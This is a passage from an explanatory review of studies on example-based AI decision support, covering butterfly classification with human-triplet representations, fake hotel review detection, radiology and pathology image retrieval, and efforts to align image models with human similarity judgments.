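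Everyone judged the same 40 photographs, which also limits how widely the butterfly result applies. The difference between the two representations in neutral support is highly significant (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁹), so other workers would very likely do similarly with these photographs and examples. The result is weaker evidence about new photographs, or about the same network retrained from a different random start. The group also used accuracy on the test data to choose among trained versions, which could make the chosen ones look better than they are.

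### Different sizes and a missing representation

The two butterfly representations differed in size as well as training, with 50 numbers per image in the human-compatible one and 512 in the classification-only one. Liu and colleagues chose these sizes based on their simulations, in which the classification-only representation scored 87.5% in neutral support with 512 numbers and 67.5% with 50. They suggest that a shorter list may force the network to discard information that matters to people but isn't needed for classification.

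By that measure, the baseline was tested at its better size, so the mismatch shouldn't have favoured the new method. But the simulation overestimated people's accuracy with this baseline by 27 points, so it is weak evidence about which size would have helped people more, and a test at equal sizes would have settled the question.

The group also left the similarity-only representation out of the studies with people, explaining that it can't predict a class and so can't be used to identify which examples belong to the predicted class and which to the other. This is a good reason to leave it out of justification and persuasive support, which both depend on a prediction. But neutral support needs only the nearest training image from each class, and the training images are already labeled. The paper reports results for neutral support with this representation on the insects.

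Because of this omission, the studies with people show only that adding human triplets to label training improved decisions. They don't show whether examples chosen only for visual similarity, without label training, would have worked as well. With the insects, the similarity-only representation did worse than the classification-only one unless the simulated person's sense of similarity suited the task perfectly. The result could be different for butterflies, because many people may find the right species easy to match by eye.

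### The group's own cautions

Liu and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may spend less time on the task than experts would, so their triplets may reflect superficial or eye-catching features. The crowdworkers spent four seconds on each butterfly question, which makes this concern credible. Laypeople also know little anatomy and may miss the most important part of an X-ray. The instructions and the entry question were meant to reduce this problem, and the group says other tasks may need more thorough preparation.

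A representation trained on human judgments may also pick up the biases of the people who supplied them. Tan and colleagues give the example of similarity judgments based on X-rays from patients of one gender or racial group, which might generalise poorly to other patients and lead to unfair results. They ask researchers to audit how they collect such data.

Persuasive support produced the highest accuracy on both tasks, but the group doesn't recommend it for practical use. It risks over-reliance, and even when the prediction is right, the farthest example of the other class may be an outlier, which could give people a false idea of what that class usually looks like. Neutral support is only a first attempt, and the group encourages others to try different ways of choosing examples, including showing more distant ones when the nearest are too alike to tell apart.

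The group expects the method to learn better representations from people with more expertise. They say experts' knowledge may change how much the examples help, but they still expect human-compatible examples to help experts more than classification-only examples do. They tested neither prediction. They hope the results with laypeople will persuade experts to take part in later studies.

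## What other studies show about examples as decision support

Liu and colleagues recruited only laypeople and hid the model's prediction from them. Decision-support tools typically show the prediction, and many of their users are specialists. Other studies cover visible predictions and specialist users, although none of them retrieved examples with a model trained on human triplets.

### Examples shown with the AI's prediction

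Lai and Tan's earlier paper, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), also tested something very similar to neutral decision support. It used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowdworkers. In one condition, people judged a review next to the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one, without seeing a prediction. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

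People who saw the examples did not do significantly better than those who saw only the review, who were no more accurate than chance. Lai and Tan suggest this is because reading two more reviews takes effort and people find it hard to judge how similar two texts are. Frequent use of "I" and "my" was one sign of a fake review in this collection, but few readers would call two reviews similar for that reason. With butterflies, the features that people notice often do indicate the class.

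Examples improved accuracy once people also saw the model's prediction, from 61.9% with the prediction alone to 69.7%. Accuracy was 72.5% with a heatmap, which shaded the ten words that weighed most in the model's decision. But the model was right 87% of the time, so people could score higher by following it more often. With the heatmap, they followed it on 78.7% of reviews. If they had followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have scored about 71%, so most of the gain probably came from following the model more. People with examples followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

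Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed this experiment using decision theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They start from an ideal decision maker who extracts everything useful from the review. This person gains nothing from an explanation, because the software computes it from the same review and the model's prediction. An explanation can therefore help only people who miss something in the review, by making the review easier to use.

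Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision maker would do with the explanation alone. They estimate that examples and heatmaps each contained 40 to 50% of the improvement over guessing that the full review would allow. (They had to regenerate the explanations, since the published data don't include the ones people saw.)

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding examples raised real people's accuracy by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 11), and adding heatmaps raised it by 10 (7 to 13). Heatmaps that shaded words at random still raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random shading gives no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit of examples may also have come from making the prediction look better supported. Liu and colleagues therefore had good reason to hide the prediction, because otherwise they could not have known whether people were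 using the examples or just following the model.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result with a different display. Their 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a short biography described. The examples were the two nearest neighbours in the training data, whatever their class, each shown with both its true label and the model's prediction. The study compared them with feature-based explanations, which showed how much each fact or word had contributed to the prediction.

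Participants judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI's prediction, half with each type of explanation. The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, so it was right on only 62.5%.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with prediction and feature-based explanation | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with prediction and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

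With examples, people made better decisions than they or the model made alone, which is rare in this field. Feature-based explanations made people more likely to accept the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people with these explanations were less accurate than they had been alone, clearly for biographies and marginally for income. With examples, their accuracy on these cases stayed about the same.

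The published counts suggest why. In 78 decisions, the model was wrong and the person saw examples. The model had also misclassified both neighbours in 23 of these, and people answered 20 of them correctly. They answered only 14 of the other 55 correctly. When the model was right, it had never misclassified both neighbours. Two visible mistakes on similar cases were therefore a very reliable sign that the model was wrong, and people generally heeded it.

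The displays in the 2023 paper don't include this warning, because they show the neighbours' true labels but not the model's predictions for them. Those predictions would be easy to add. But if the classifier labels almost all its training images correctly, there would be few mistakes to show, so the neighbours might have to come from images it wasn't trained on.

When the model was right and people had first answered wrongly, they switched to the right answer less often with examples than with feature-based explanations. The rates were 67% versus 71% for income cases and 58% versus 72% for biographies.

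Valerie Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. Participants always saw the prediction with an explanation, and they had already judged the cases once, which may account for some of the improvement over working alone. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more trustworthy, since both had the same advantage. The wider evidence is mixed. The same paper cites an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature-based explanations at helping people decide when to rely on a model.

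### Retrieved images for doctors

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose chest X-rays. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three in each of four experimental conditions, choosing from 14 options. In the retrieval condition, they saw the AI's diagnosis and four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as showing that diagnosis. This resembles justification, except that the four images were typical cases of the predicted diagnosis rather than the new image's nearest neighbours.

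The table gives the physicians' accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals. The saliency map highlighted the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to the AI's diagnosis.

| Shown with the X-ray | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% (33–58) | 24% (10–39) |
| AI diagnosis | 64% (51–76) | 27% (13–42) |
| AI diagnosis and saliency map | 65% (52–77) | 25% (11–39) |
| AI diagnosis and four retrieved X-rays | 69% (57–81) | 27% (12–43) |

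Most of the improvement came from the AI's diagnosis. The retrieved X-rays added five points when the AI was right, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the true effect could easily be zero. Solomon and colleagues describe roughly 70% as the highest "overall accuracy", but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. The AI was right on two thirds of all the X-rays, so the averages imply an overall accuracy of about 55% with retrieved X-rays, 52% with the diagnosis alone and 38% unaided, compared with 67% for the AI alone.

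When the AI was wrong, physicians were right about a quarter of the time in every condition, including when they had no help. Those X-rays were probably harder. The wrong diagnoses did no measurable harm, but the retrieved X-rays didn't help physicians catch them either. One possible reason is that all four images showed the diagnosis the AI suggested, so a physician who suspected something else had no example of it for comparison. Neutral decision support avoids this by showing an example of each class, but with 14 possible answers that would crowd the screen.

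The study also found that retrieved X-rays helped most when physicians had little confidence in their answers. In those cases, physicians who saw the retrieved X-rays were right about 30% of the time, compared with 15% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. But each physician judged only three X-rays per condition, so these percentages are probably based on few answers.

Pathologists improved much more in a test of PathSearch, a search system for scanned tissue slides. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained it on 6,926 slides paired with their pathology reports. Its representation therefore draws on expert knowledge from these reports rather than from pathologists' judgments of which slides look alike.

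Four pathologists with 3 to 16 years of experience graded 25 liver cancers on a four-level scale and checked 25 lymph-node slides for the spread of breast cancer. At least a month later, they judged the same slides again, this time with the five most similar slides PathSearch found for each one. Their average accuracy at grading rose from 51% to 81%, and all four improved. For lymph nodes, average accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but one pathologist's accuracy fell from 92% to 88% while their confidence increased.

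The unaided session always came first, so the study can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of seeing the slides a second time. A 30-point gain is probably too large for practice alone to explain, but part of it may come from the pathologists grading tumours more consistently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.20 to 0.54 with retrieved slides. In PathSearch's automated tests, the retrieved liver slides came from the same hospital as the slide being graded. If that was also true here, the pathologists could have learned where that hospital draws the line between grades, which is useful but different from recognising a disease by its resemblance to an earlier case.

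Tan's group has since worked with radiologists too, but gave them predictions instead of retrieved cases. Chacha Chen's dissertation, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (2025), which Tan supervised, describes two studies in which eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The AI gave a yes-or-no prediction and outlined any suspected tumour.

In the first study, the radiologists diagnosed 75 cases alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone scored 69.3%. Before the second study, they received feedback on how they and the AI had done. In that study, they saw the AI's answer from the start and scored 69.6% on 100 cases, half of them new, compared with 76.0% for the AI.

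Chacha Chen, also a co-author of the 2023 paper, attributes the shortfall mainly to radiologists relying too little on the AI. A retrieved case might help, since a radiologist who doubts the AI's outline could compare it with a similar tumour confirmed by biopsy. But it might also make a wrong outline more convincing. The dissertation doesn't test either possibility, but its analysis suggests that diagnosing cancer only when both the radiologist and the AI detect it would be a simpler way to do better than either does alone.

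Another reason for caution is that specialists may already know what an example would show them. Guo and colleagues estimated how much examples could add to doctors' decisions about heart problems on chest X-rays, using the nearest case with the same predicted label and the nearest with a different one. These examples contained more useful information than two common feature-based explanations, but added little to the doctors' own decisions. The result is only suggestive, because the study simulated those decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports. Laypeople have much less knowledge to draw on, so the large gains in the Chicago experiments may not carry over to radiologists.

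### Which kind of similarity

Liu and colleagues collected a few thousand judgments about one narrow set of pictures at a time. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to make general-purpose image models agree with human similarity judgments. Their data came from people who saw three images and picked the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair.

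They first adjusted the representation of a large existing model to match these choices. This "teacher" correctly predicted 61.7% of unseen choices. Guessing would get 33%, and disagreement between people limits accuracy to about 67%. The researchers then used the teacher to predict choices for many new triplets from ImageNet, and trained other models to reproduce its predictions and their uncertainty. Training on a teacher's predictions might also help with decision support, since in the insect simulation the benefit in neutral support shrank as the number of triplets fell.

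To test the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human judgments at three levels. Some triplets compared very different things, some compared members of one category, and some tested where a category ends. The table gives the range of agreement with people across models.

| Level | Before alignment | After alignment | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
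| Fine differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The results support the 2023 paper's argument that labels alone don't teach a model which images people find alike. Models trained on labels were close to human agreement on category boundaries, but one of them, the standard classifier ViT-B, scored lowest at the other two levels.

The largest gains came at the broad level, which matters least for choosing between two kinds of insect or two readings of an X-ray. Before alignment, for example, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Alignment moved them closer to other animals. This similarity in meaning helps a person only if they already know what the pictures show. Someone deciding between "butterfly" and "moth" needs visual similarity, which the Chicago group asked its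 workers to judge.

At the fine level, alignment helped less, and no aligned model quite reached the level of agreement among people. DINOv1, originally trained without labels or human judgments, scored 63% at this level both before and after alignment. A classifier built on a representation like DINOv1's might therefore be a stronger baseline for the Chicago experiments. It might retrieve convincing neighbours without any triplets, while still using a single representation for its predictions and its examples.

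Both papers found that a model can learn human similarity without becoming worse at classification. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained classifiers on one labelled image per class, alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also showed people triplets on which an aligned and an unaligned model disagreed, and every participant agreed with the aligned model more often. Liu and colleagues found only a slight preference for the aligned representation's examples in the butterfly experiment, but they compared the retrieved examples for every test photograph, including those for which both representations may have found a good match. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether their aligned models help people make decisions.

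### Whether the nearest case is the best one to show

In their 2023 paper, Tan and colleagues assume that people find the most similar example and copy its label. In Valerie Chen and colleagues' study, copying the nearest neighbour's true label would have given 63% accuracy on income and 60% on biographies, but participants reached 71% on both. Their comments as they worked show that they checked whether an example resembled the new case in ways they thought mattered, and allowed for the differences. One participant, seeing a similar profile, decided that the new person earned over $50,000 because they worked longer hours. Another rejected the AI's answer, "teacher", after noticing that the biography and both examples, which described professors, mentioned "sophisticated" art venues.

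If people reason like this, the most useful example may be one whose differences from the new case are easy to interpret, even if another example looks more like the new case. Interpreting differences is easier with a table of facts than with a chest X-ray, where a layperson may not know which differences matter. The instructions in the Chicago experiments also gave people little reason to think about differences.

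Valerie Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which examples helped people detect a model's errors, usually because people noticed that the examples didn't resemble the case. People in the butterfly experiment couldn't see the model's prediction, so a neighbour that looked unlike the case could only mislead them. When people can see the prediction, such a neighbour may give them a reason to doubt it. A human-compatible representation could remove that warning by finding a similar-looking example in the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong.
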